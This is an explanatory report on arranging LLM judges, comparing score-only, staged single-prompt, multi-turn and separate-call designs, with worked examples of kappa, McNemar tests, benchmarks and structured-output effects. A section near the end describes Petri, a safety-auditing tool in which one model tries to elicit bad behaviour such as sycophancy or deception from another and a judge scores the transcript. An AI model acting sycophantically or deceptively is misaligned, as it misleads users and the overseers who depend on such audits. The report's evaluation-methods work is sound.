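# Single-pass and multi-turn LLM judging: whether ordered reasoning stages in one prompt make evaluators more reliable

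## LLM judges, the ways to arrange their work, and how reliability is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text one token, or word fragment, at a time. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted or trained to score, label or compare pieces of text. Companies use judges to test chatbots before release, and researchers use them to rank models. Judges are useful because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, work poorly when many different answers would be good.

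A developer can have an LLM judge score immediately or first write an analysis in a fixed order of steps. The judge can complete the steps and the score in one response, or a program can lead it through them over several messages or independent requests. Extra requests add time and expense, so it matters whether they make verdicts more reliable than ordered steps in a single prompt do.

### What a judge takes in and returns

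*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to evaluate and, optionally, a reference such as a correct answer. It returns a result, and may add an explanation of the result and feedback on how to improve the item. The written grading standard is the rubric, and each requirement in it is a criterion.

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one response alone, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a drawback of each method. In pairwise judging, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten chatbots make 45 pairs. Pointwise judging scales better but can miss a slight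 difference between two good answers.

The two modes can also contradict each other. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give response A a 5 and response B a 4, then prefer B when comparing them side by side. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested this with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 pairs of closely matched responses. The average gap between the two responses' scores on a ten-point scale was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges still picked winners in pairwise mode. A finding about pairwise judges may therefore not hold for pointwise ones.

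### Four arrangements of one grading task

Suppose a pupil answers the question "Why does ice float?" by writing that ice floats because it is less dense than water, and that water shrinks when it freezes. The first claim is right, but the second is wrong because water expands when it freezes. The rubric gives one point for naming density as the cause, one for making no false statement and one for wording a ten-year-old could follow. A careful grader would give two points out of three.

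In the simplest arrangement, the judge receives the question, the answer and the rubric in one request, with an instruction to reply with only a number. It replies "2", or it misses the false sentence and replies "3". The model has to do any weighing of the criteria internally before it outputs that digit, and nobody can read that weighing afterwards.

Single-pass staged judging also uses one request, but the prompt lists ordered stages for the judge to complete in one response: list the factual claims in the answer, check each claim, go through the three criteria, and give the total. A language model generates each token based on the text before it, so the note that water does not shrink on freezing is available when the judge reaches the criterion about false statements. A looser prompt might ask only for some reasoning before the score. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is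 called a chain of thought, and it is a free chain of thought when the prompt leaves the steps and their order to the model.

In multi-turn judging, the program requests each stage in a separate message. It first asks the judge to list the claims, then to check them, then to give points on each criterion, and finally to give the total. The program sends the whole conversation so far with every message, so the judge can see its earlier answers. This is similar to a single staged response, where the model can also see its own analysis when it scores. But in a conversation, the judge can write each stage before it receives any instruction about the next, and a program or a person can intervene between stages. If the program asks for one criterion's points at a time, an early score may also influence a later one, an effect that psychologists call anchoring.

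In separate-call judging, the calls share no history. The program sends three independent requests, one per criterion, and adds up the points itself. The request about wording does not include what the judge wrote about the false sentence. When a program combines the outputs of several calls, or copies one call's output into another's prompt, the calls form a judging pipeline.

| Arrangement | Requests | Written analysis before the score | Fixed stages | Earlier answers in view |
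|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | One | No | No | None |
| Single-pass staged judging | One | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the same response |
| Multi-turn judging | Several, in one conversation | Usually | Usually | Yes, as earlier messages |
| Separate-call judging | Several, independent | Optional | Only through the division into calls | Only if the program copies them in |

An experiment that compares a score given without reasons with three separate calls, each with written reasons, changes several columns of this table at once. If the separate calls do better, the gain may come from writing out reasons or from splitting the work, and the result alone does not show which.

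In this report, "multi-turn judging" means that the judge works over several messages, whatever it is grading. The literature also uses the phrase for grading a multi-turn conversation, which the judge may do in a single answer. Zheng and colleagues, for example, use the heading "Multi-turn judge" for a judge that grades a two-turn conversation, a task for which they also compared using one prompt with using two.

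### Two meanings of reliability

A judge's reliability can mean human agreement, which is how closely its verdicts match those of human graders, or run-to-run consistency, which is how often it gives the same verdict when it judges the same item again. Consistency alone doesn't make a judge useful, since a judge that passes every answer is perfectly consistent but doesn't separate good answers from bad ones.

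Real judges can come close to accepting everything. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models checked feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid items. High overall accuracy hid the problem, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. On such a set, a judge that accepts 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones is right about 90.7% of the time, while a judge that accepts everything is right 92.5% of the time.

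Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured models' self-consistency and their agreement with people on the same items. Nine people and two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 short responses from 0 to 100, and each model scored every response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times on 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, so the more consistent model agreed less with people. Disagreement among the people is unlikely to explain these low correlations, because the average correlation between any two people's scores was 0.967. Both models are weak judges by 2026 standards, and stronger ones would agree better with people, but the result still shows that a judge's self-consistency can't be taken as evidence that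 it agrees with others.

Consistency is still worth measuring because many judges lack it. Yagubyan ran each pairwise comparison 50 times and counted the share of runs that departed from the majority verdict. The average was 13.6%, and the share exceeded 20% on 28% of the questions. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero reduced these flips but did not eliminate them. Two design choices raised the flip rate. The responses were deliberately close in quality, and their order changed at random between runs, so some flips may reflect order rather than chance.

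In pairwise judging, a tester can measure the effect of order by presenting the same two responses in reverse and counting how often the judge still prefers the same one. Zheng and colleagues tried this in 2023 on pairs of nearly identical answers. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's figure to 77.5%, but the researchers warned that higher consistency might not mean higher accuracy. Newer judges are more consistent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reversed the order for eight recent open models. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts, and four releases by the Chinese company MiniMax changed between 11.7% and 14.7%.

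Like agreement between runs, agreement after a swap does not show that a judge is right, because the judge can be wrong in both orders. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on pairs in which the worse response looked more polished. On one group of pairs, GPT-4 had a swap agreement of 89.6% and an accuracy of 64.2%.

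### The benchmarks that supply the verdicts

To measure agreement or accuracy, a tester needs items with a verdict already attached. Most experiments on the design of judges draw on four collections:

- MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions, with about 3,000 votes by human experts on which of two chatbots answered better.
- LLMBar, from Zeng and colleagues, has 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often in a more engaging tone.
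- RewardBench, which *RewardBench* (2024) introduced for testing reward models (models that score text in order to train other models), joins each prompt to a chosen and a rejected response, across chat, reasoning and safety.
- JudgeBench, from Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, has 350 pairs of one correct and one subtly wrong response to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

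These collections record different kinds of verdicts. MT-Bench records preferences, about which people often disagree. When ties were excluded, two human graders agreed on 81% of first-turn votes, and GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85%. When ties were included, the figures fell to 63% and 66%, so "85% agreement" means little without knowing how ties were treated. LLMBar includes only pairs in which one response is objectively better, and its expert annotators agreed on 94% of them. In JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues replace preferences with correctness, which they establish by a known answer or a test. They present every pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a judge that always picks the first response scores zero.

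The collections also overlap. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) points out that RewardBench's 2,985 prompts include material from MT-Bench and adversarial pairs from LLMBar, so a design that gains on both LLMBar and RewardBench has partly been tested on the same material. Scores on all four collections become outdated quickly. On LLMBar, GPT-4 with a plain prompt averaged 77.2% in 2023, and Yang and colleagues report 90.0% for GLM-5.1. RewardBench has a harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), in which models must pick the one right response among four. Chance gives 25% instead of 50%, and models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

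### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement flatters a judge when most answers deserve the same verdict, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement that graders reached with the agreement they would reach by chance if each kept the same pass rate but handed out verdicts without looking:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

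Take 100 answers that a human and a judge have each marked pass or fail.

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two agree on 65 + 20 = 85 answers, an observed agreement of 0.85. The judge passes 75% of the answers and the human 70%. By chance, both would pass an answer with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 and both would fail it with probability 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, so chance agreement is 0.60. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, which means the observed agreement is 62.5% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

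The judge that passes everything agrees with the human on the 70 answers that the human passes, but chance agreement is also 0.70, so kappa is zero. The agreeable judge from the programming example is right 90.7% of the time but has a kappa of about 0.24.

Agreement between people on the same task is a better yardstick for a judge's kappa than the common convention that calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, found an average kappa of 0.801 between human experts who compared answers with a reference. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a recent judge agreed with annotators on 86.7% of a set of yes-or-no labels (kappa 0.71), while the annotators agreed with one another on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). A judge this close to human agreement has little to gain on that rubric from a rearranged prompt. A model's agreement can fall sharply on altered material,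 however. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews ten medical studies with kappas between 0.59 and 0.88 and a median of 0.78, but it also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when the medical concepts it had to validate were deliberately changed.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) switched from kappa to a close relative, Scott's pi, because statisticians had documented theoretical faults in kappa. Scott's pi calculates chance agreement from the pooled pass rate of both graders. It comes to 0.624 in the example above, so the choice between the two hardly matters there, and correcting for chance at all matters much more. When Thakur and colleagues had judges from 2023 and 2024 mark trivia answers from nine models, some judges with over 90% raw agreement still put a model's total score more than ten points away from the human one.

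Correlation, the other common measure for numerical scores, measures whether judge and human scores rise and fall together, but it is unaffected by a constant offset. In an example from Han and colleagues, a judge that marks everything 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 could have a correlation of 0.95 with the human scores but a kappa of only 0.45. Of the 54 models they tested as judges, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80, and 27 of those also agreed with the human graders about as well as, or better than, the graders agreed with each other.

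### Why small gains mislead

Suppose two judge designs, A and B, grade the same 200 items with known verdicts. Both are right on 140 items and both are wrong on 30. Only A is right on 20, and only B is right on 10. A's accuracy is therefore 80% and B's is 75%, and the five-point lead seems to favor adopting A.

The 170 items on which the designs do equally well carry no information about which is better, so the test uses only the other 30. If the designs were equally good, each of those items would be as likely to favour A as B, and the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 10 in either direction would be about 0.10. The difference is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. This paired comparison is the exact form of McNemar's test. It suits judge designs because both can grade the same items, and it is more sensitive than a test that treats the two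 accuracies as coming from separate samples, which here would give about 0.23.

How many items would settle the matter? Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the one-in-twenty threshold:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap between the two systems and σ² is the variance of their item-by-item difference. In the example, δ is 0.05 and σ² is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, so N is roughly 460 items, more than LLMBar or JudgeBench contains. N grows when the systems disagree more often. Kotawala's own example, 65% against 60% with a correlation of 0.3 between the two systems' results, requires 1,028 items because exactly one system is right on about a third of the items.

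Many published gains are smaller than five points. Yang and colleagues used exact McNemar tests to compare neighbouring models in two families, 18 comparisons in all. Because 18 tests can be expected to produce about one false positive, they applied Holm's correction, which tightens the threshold to allow for the number of tests. Only two differences remained significant, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next one up. Such testing is rare. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

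The test above also assumes that each design's verdicts are fixed, although a second run would change some of them. With judges as inconsistent as Yagubyan's, verdicts can change between runs on as many items as A and B disagree on in the example. A careful comparison therefore involves running each design several times and checking whether the designs differ from each other by more than runs of the same design do.

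A separate problem arises when a judge's scores are used to compare two chatbots. Researchers often report high agreement with humans and then run significance tests on the judge's raw scores as if people had given them. Arawjo found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive peaks when agreement is "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that a small, consistent bias toward one chatbot is more likely to produce a significant result when the scores contain little random noise. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's error from a small sample of human grades and corrects the comparison for it. This correction would still be needed if any of the four arrangements achieved high agreement.

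### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers can attribute a gain to the arrangement of the work only if the model, the rubric text, the reference answer, the token budget and the number of samples stay the same. Changing any one of these can shift results by more than the five points in the example.

The choice of model matters most. Yang and colleagues tested several judges on LLMBar with one fixed prompt, and they scored from 46.3% to 90.0%. No plausible change of prompt would make up a difference that large. A pipeline that gives its final step to a stronger model changes the model as well as the arrangement.

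The effect of rubric text is easier to overlook, because a staged prompt nearly always contains more guidance than the bare prompt it is compared with. Zeng and colleagues added a few general rules to GPT-4's plain prompt, such as prioritizing honest execution of the instruction, but still asked only for a verdict. Average accuracy on LLMBar rose from 77.2% to 83.7%. If the same rules had been part of a list of stages, the improvement would have looked like an effect of the stages. Wording alone also has an effect. In Yagubyan's test, two prompts with the same meaning led to different majority verdicts in 25% of cases. The scoring scale is also part of the rubric. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several scales and found that human and judge scores matched most closely on 0–5 and least closely on 0–10.

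An improvement that a reader attributes to a pipeline may come from a reference answer. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. They then had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate call and showed it that solution while it graded, which reduced the failures to 3 of 20. Because this design adds both a separate call and a reference answer, isolating the effect of the call would require giving the single-prompt judge the same solution.

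The token budget is the amount of text a judge may write. Three calls that each allow 200 tokens of analysis provide three times the space of one response limited to 200, so any advantage of the calls might come from longer reasoning. Several calls can also act as repeated samples if they ask the same question more than once. Extra samples from the same judge improve accuracy little when its errors repeat. For Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, majority votes over one, three and five samples had accuracies of 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. Extra samples improve consistency much more. Yagubyan needed 11 runs on average for the majority to match the verdict of all 50 runs with 95% probability. If a five-call design seems more consistent than a single response, the vote may be the reason.

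The software that reads the verdicts needs the same scrutiny, since a design with several calls has more places where a reply can come back in the wrong format. In the programming study by Jain and colleagues, about 9.7% of the outputs lacked a usable label. Repairs cut that to 3.5%, and the largest error of a 14-judge majority vote fell from 14.8% to 4.8% with no change to any judge. When Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B debate a stronger model, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points between the opening round and the final verdict. But their program counted every unreadable reply in the opening round as a vote for response A and did not record how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

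## How a single-pass prompt with ordered stages works

The stages in single-pass judging prompts vary, but a common sequence is to restate the task, quote evidence, test each criterion, weigh the findings and give a score.

### A worked example

A complete staged prompt for the pupil's answer about floating ice could read:

> Grade a pupil's answer to the question below. Complete these five stages in order and label each one.
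>
> 1. TASK: State in one or two sentences what the question asks and what earns points.
> 2. EVIDENCE: Copy, word for word, each passage that bears on a criterion. Do not comment yet.
> 3. CRITERIA: For each criterion, write "met" or "not met", name the passage that decides it and give a reason.
> 4. WEIGHING: Check whether any findings conflict and whether you have penalized the same fault twice. Correct the findings if necessary.
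> 5. SCORE: Write the number of criteria met, from 0 to 3.
>
> Question: Why does ice float?
>
> Criteria: (a) names density as the cause; (b) makes no false statement; (c) uses wording a ten-year-old could follow.
>
> Answer: Ice floats because it is less dense than water. Water shrinks when it freezes.

A careful judge might respond as follows.

| Stage | What the judge writes | What the next stage can use |
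|---|---|---|
| Task | The pupil must explain why ice floats. Each of three criteria earns one point. | A short statement of the standard |
| Evidence | (i) "it is less dense than water" (ii) "Water shrinks when it freezes." | Two numbered passages to test |
| Criteria | (a) Met: passage (i) names density. (b) Not met: passage (ii) is false, because water expands when it freezes. (c) Met: the sentences are short and the words familiar. | Three findings with reasons |
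| Weighing | Passage (ii) contradicts passage (i), since shrinking would make ice denser. But (a) only asks the pupil to name density, and the error already costs the point for (b). No change. | Findings that the judge has checked against each other |
| Score | 2 | |

Every finished stage becomes part of the input to the next one. If x is the prompt and r₁ to r₄ are the first four stages, the judge draws its score s from the distribution

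P(s | x, r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄)

A judge that replies with only a number draws it from P(s | x). The staged judge can do better only if r₁ to r₄ contain something useful that the model would not have worked out internally, and it will do worse if they contain a mistake it then relies on. Suppose it omits the sentence about shrinking from the evidence. It could still notice the sentence in the prompt at the next stage, but it is instructed to decide each criterion from a quoted passage, and with no false passage on the list it will probably mark criterion (b) as met.

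The judge can't go back and edit an earlier stage, so the prompt includes a weighing stage where it can correct itself before giving the score. In the example, a judge might also have failed the pupil on criterion (a) because the second sentence contradicts the first. In the weighing stage, it could then have identified that it had penalized the same error twice.

The stages set the order in which the judge writes, but the whole prompt is available to it from the start. When the judge restates the task, it already has the pupil's answer and the instructions for all the later stages. A persuasive answer can therefore lead the judge to describe the task in a way that suits that answer. In a pipeline, the program can withhold the answer until the judge has written down what a good one should contain.

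### Two designs from 2023

Two widely used judge designs from 2023 contain ordered steps, but only one of them makes the judge write the steps out. The other is G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues introduced in a paper of the same name. It works like this:

1. A researcher writes a description of the task and defines a criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. A language model reads the description and writes a list of evaluation steps. For coherence, the steps are roughly to identify the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. The model does this once per criterion, not once per summary.
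3. A program puts these steps into a prompt, followed by the article, the summary and a short form that asks for the score only.
4. The judge fills in the form. The program then multiplies each possible score by the probability that the judge gives it and adds up the results, so a judge that puts 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4 yields a score of 3.4.

GPT-4 did not provide probabilities for its outputs at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues had it answer 20 times and used the frequency of each score instead.

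G-Eval calls its list of steps a chain of thought, but the judge doesn't write out any of the steps while grading. It has to follow them internally before it outputs a digit. G-Eval is therefore closer to score-only judging than to single-pass staged judging, although its prompt looks much like a staged one. Its agreement with human graders is not evidence that written stages help, because the detailed instructions and the averaging over 20 samples could each account for a gain.

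In the default pairwise prompt for MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues asked for a free chain of thought, telling the judge to begin by comparing the two responses and to give a short explanation before its verdict. For mathematics and reasoning questions, they wrote a version with fixed stages. The judge first solves the problem step by step, then compares both answers with its own solution, identifies and corrects any mistakes, and finally gives a verdict.

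In the mathematics test described earlier, the solve-first prompt reduced GPT-4's failures from 14 to 6 out of 20, compared with 3 when a separate call supplied a reference solution.

The drop from 14 to 6 suggests that a well-chosen first stage can help a great deal, but the criteria also changed. The default prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, whereas the solve-first prompt listed only correctness and helpfulness. The shorter list would probably have made the judge focus more on wrong answers even without solving the problem. The solve-first and reference-guided prompts used the same short list, so the comparison between them is cleaner, but the gap between 6 and 3 is too small to rank them. Even if the reference had corrected the judgment in three trials and introduced no new errors, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.25.

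Zheng and colleagues also read the judge's solutions, which are better evidence for using a separate call than the counts are. In many cases, the judge that was told to solve the problem first made exactly the same mistake as the answers it was grading. GPT-4 could often solve such problems when it saw only the question, so the answers in the prompt had evidently misled it. A separate call hides the answers from the judge while it solves the problem, which no ordering of stages within a single prompt can do.

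Researchers later applied the solve-first order to ordinary chat. *PopAlign* (2024) includes a prompt that tells GPT-4 to write its own reply to the user, compare the two replies being judged with it, correct any mistakes, and only then consider whether the replies are helpful, relevant and concise. The judge's own answer is a check on the facts in a mathematics problem, but an open-ended request has many good replies, and the judge may mark one down for differing from its own.

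### Ways to enforce the order

A developer can tell the judge to follow the stages, as in the ice example. This takes no extra setup and works with any model, but the judge can still merge two stages or open with its conclusion.

Tagged sections make it easier to detect when the judge departs from the prescribed stages. The prompt asks the judge to put each stage inside a pair of named tags, such as "evidence" or "score", though the judge can still leave out a tag. A program can use the tags to find each stage, check that none is missing and read the score without mistaking another number in the analysis for it.

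An output schema is a formal description of the fields that a response must contain. In JSON, a common data format, the response about ice would have this shape:

```
{
  "task": "...",
  "evidence": ["...", "..."],
  "criteria": {"a": "...", "b": "...", "c": "..."},
  "weighing": "...",
  "score": 2
}
```

If the score field came first, the judge would choose a number before writing any analysis, and the other fields could only justify that number. JSON attaches no meaning to the order of fields, and some software rearranges them, so developers can check the raw text to see what the judge wrote first.

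A schema in a prompt is only a request, but software can enforce it through constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and scales up the rest:

P_C(token) = P(token) / Z, for tokens that the format allows

Here Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the judge has reached the score field and gives "2" a probability of 0.60, "3" a probability of 0.20, and words such as "Total" the remaining 0.20. If the field accepts only digits, Z is 0.80, and the probabilities become 0.75 for "2" and 0.25 for "3".

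In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) use this formula to prove that enforcement can't lower the chance of a correct final answer if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer all stay the same. The proof works because dividing a probability by a number no greater than one never makes it smaller. It also requires that the format allow the correct answer. For example, if a rubric gives half points but the score field accepts only whole numbers, a judge that correctly arrives at 2.5 cannot report it.

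With rejection, a program checks the finished response and reruns the prompt if a stage is missing. If 10% of responses are incomplete and failures are independent, three retries reduce the share to one in 10,000. In practice, failures are likely to recur on the same items, such as long answers where the judge runs out of space. A developer who drops those items instead of retrying them will measure the judge on an easier set.

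A program can check some of what each stage contains, as well as whether the stage exists. In the ice example, it could confirm that both quotations appear word for word in the pupil's answer, that the judge has ruled on all three criteria, and that the score equals the number of criteria marked "met". It can't check facts, such as whether water shrinks when it freezes.

### Whether a schema harms the reasoning inside it

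Developers have long suspected that models reason less well when they must write in a rigid format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested this on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing. They compared ten models' answers when no format was required with their answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The schemas they show for mathematics put a reasoning field before the answer field, as a staged judge's schema would.

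The six open-weight models (3 to 32 billion parameters) did worse on average when asked to answer in a set format. Of 144 comparisons on the three reasoning tasks, 76 showed a statistically significant difference, and 72 of those were losses. Most of the loss came from the request itself, which lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points even without enforcement. Enforcing the format through constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6 points. Enforcement raised the share of valid responses from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not make the answers more accurate.

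Shorter reasoning may explain part of the loss. In about 110,000 pairs of responses, the formatted one was shorter 71% of the time. Answers that were right in free text most often became wrong where the format changed the response length most, in either direction. This is only a correlation, and harder questions could affect both length and accuracy. Developers can still check whether a judge's analysis gets shorter when it moves into a schema.

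Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about enforcement. They tested open models of a similar size and found that constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and expected format were the same. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of four names. When the reasoning before the answer was identical, constraining the answer's form and content raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 60.7% to 66.1% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 86.8% to 89.9%.

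The two results conflict less than they seem to, because both groups attribute most of the damage to the prompt rather than the decoder, and they scored malformed responses differently. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their program could not extract it in the required format, so enforcing the format could raise scores even if the answers didn't improve. Lee and colleagues searched malformed responses for the answer by other means, which left little for enforcement to fix. Enforcement is therefore more likely to help a developer whose judging software rejects malformed scores than one whose software can recover them.

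Model size and training matter too. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that models with fewer than three billion parameters are especially at risk of giving a wrong answer that fits the schema perfectly, because field names, brackets and quotation marks make up a larger part of what they have to process. In Lee and colleagues' test, three recent commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points on average when asked for a format, while an older one, GPT-5 nano, lost 5.2.

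Some of the gains came from the structure. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did better on logic puzzles in every structured format than in free responses, by as much as 13.5 points. Lee and colleagues examined 100 of these improvements for each model and found that the free responses had mostly failed through real reasoning errors. Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model, tended to start its free responses by filling in a table before working through the clues. The JSON schema made it reason in order first, and its accuracy rose by about 8 points.

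An imposed order therefore helps when it replaces a worse one. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point formally. A constraint guarantees failure if it removes every good line of reasoning and success if it removes every bad one. Real constraints remove some of each, so nobody can know their effect without testing them.

None of these experiments had models grade text. A JSON schema probably does little harm to a judge built on a recent commercial model, but the experiments covered only four such models from three companies. A developer using a small open model as a judge should compare the schema with plain labeled stages before adopting it.

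If the schema does cause harm, the judge can reason freely first and format its answer afterwards. Lee and colleagues had the open models answer in free text and then rewrite the answer in the required format in a second call. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in only 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. If a single-pass judge must write its whole analysis in JSON while a pipeline's first call has no required format, the pipeline may therefore win for that reason alone.

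A single call can also separate reasoning from formatting. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger, and the software then enforces the format for the rest of the response. This added only 5 to 20 tokens and made every response valid. However, the model can produce the trigger too early, which cuts the reasoning short. For the ice prompt, this approach would mean leaving the first four stages as labeled text and enforcing a format only for the score.

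### Full forms with poor judgments inside

Requiring a field ensures that the judge writes something in it. Lee and colleagues found that 16% of Olmo 3.1 32B's free responses to the logic puzzles were guesses with no reasoning, and that a required reasoning field prevented them.

But a model can also fill a field with useless text. When the same researchers enforced XML on GPT-5.4 nano, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points. Instead of calculating, the model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field. The placeholders were all valid XML, and its responses shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. With an identical prompt, GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%, while the previous model, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7%. GPT-5.4 nano had no such trouble with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output had concentrated on that format.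 A staged judge that worked well with one model may therefore start filling stages with placeholders after an upgrade.

In the ice example, an empty evidence stage might read "see the answer above" and an empty criteria stage "all criteria considered". Both would pass a check for missing stages. Requiring exact quotations makes empty stages harder to produce, since a program can search the answer for the quoted words, but a judge can still quote a passage that is irrelevant to the criterion.

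A judge can write a full and relevant analysis and still give a score that does not follow from it. An example from Zheng and colleagues, with GPT-4 as the judge in 2023, shows two ways this can happen. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly worked out the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but gave their sum as $295, matching the second chatbot's wrong answer, and declared that chatbot right. GPT-4 gave its formal verdict at the end, as the prompt required, but it had already said in its first sentence, before doing any arithmetic, that the second chatbot was correct.

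A stronger model would not make this mistake, but a schema would not have caught it. The order of fields fixes where the score appears, but a judge can still state its opinion at the start of the first field. An instruction such as "Do not comment yet" in the evidence stage of the ice prompt is meant to delay that opinion, and a field that accepts only exact quotations would enforce the delay more strictly.

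A program can do the last step when that step is mechanical. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) uses a judge to compare two possible actions of an AI that facilitates group discussions. The judge scores the timing of each action from 1 to 5 and, if the action is to speak, scores its content as well. The overall score is the average of the two, or the timing score alone if the action is to stay silent. A program then makes the judge's stated verdict match the overall scores, with equal scores counted as a tie. This keeps the verdict consistent with the scores, though the scores themselves can still contradict the evidence. The same fix would work for the ice prompt, where the program could count the criteria marked "met" and ignore the judge's own total. It would not work for a rubric scored by overall impression, because no formula converts the findings into a score.

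### Staged judges in AI safety evaluation

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge that rates a response from 1 to 10 against one stated objective and returns a JSON object with "reasoning" first and "score" second. The reasoning must compare the response directly with the rubric and the worked examples and explain the choice of score. Putting the reasoning before the score is right, but the prompt does not require quotations, so a program could check little more than whether the analysis exists. The prompt also requires reasoning that "justifies your score", which could encourage the judge to choose a number first and defend it afterwards.

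A more widely used safety judge is part of Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. In Petri, one model acts as a user and tries to draw out bad behavior from a second model, and a third model judges the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs and a team at the UK AI Security Institute now develop it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 built-in dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy, each scored from 1 to 10.

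Petri's judge has to support its scores with evidence. Petri's *Scorer* page, which covers the original version, says the judge returns scores, a summary, a justification and exact quotations from the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes the current version, in which the transcript's messages are numbered so that the judge can cite them. A person who doubts a score can go straight to the message behind it.

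It is less clear whether Petri's judge must quote its evidence before it scores. HackerNoon describes the judge as first extracting highlights and citations, then basing its analysis on them. The official documentation lists the parts of the judge's output but does not specify their order. Developers who want quotations first can require them by replacing the judge's prompt, using a setting described on Petri's *Scorers* page.

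In the current version, the judge may not explain a score of 1, and reordering the stages would not fix this. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* describes written justifications only for dimensions that score above 1. On most dimensions, a 1 means the judge found nothing wrong, so a judge that overlooks a deception and gives a 1 may leave no reasoning to check. A person would have to read the transcript to find the error, and Anthropic recommends reading transcripts alongside the scores.

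## What writing the reasoning first does to the score

Written reasons can affect a score only if the judge writes them before the score. A judge that reasons first draws its score s from p(s | x, r), where x is the prompt and r is the reasons. If the judge scores first, it draws s from p(s | x) and then r from p(r | x, s), so its reasons depend on its score.

### Reasons before or after the score

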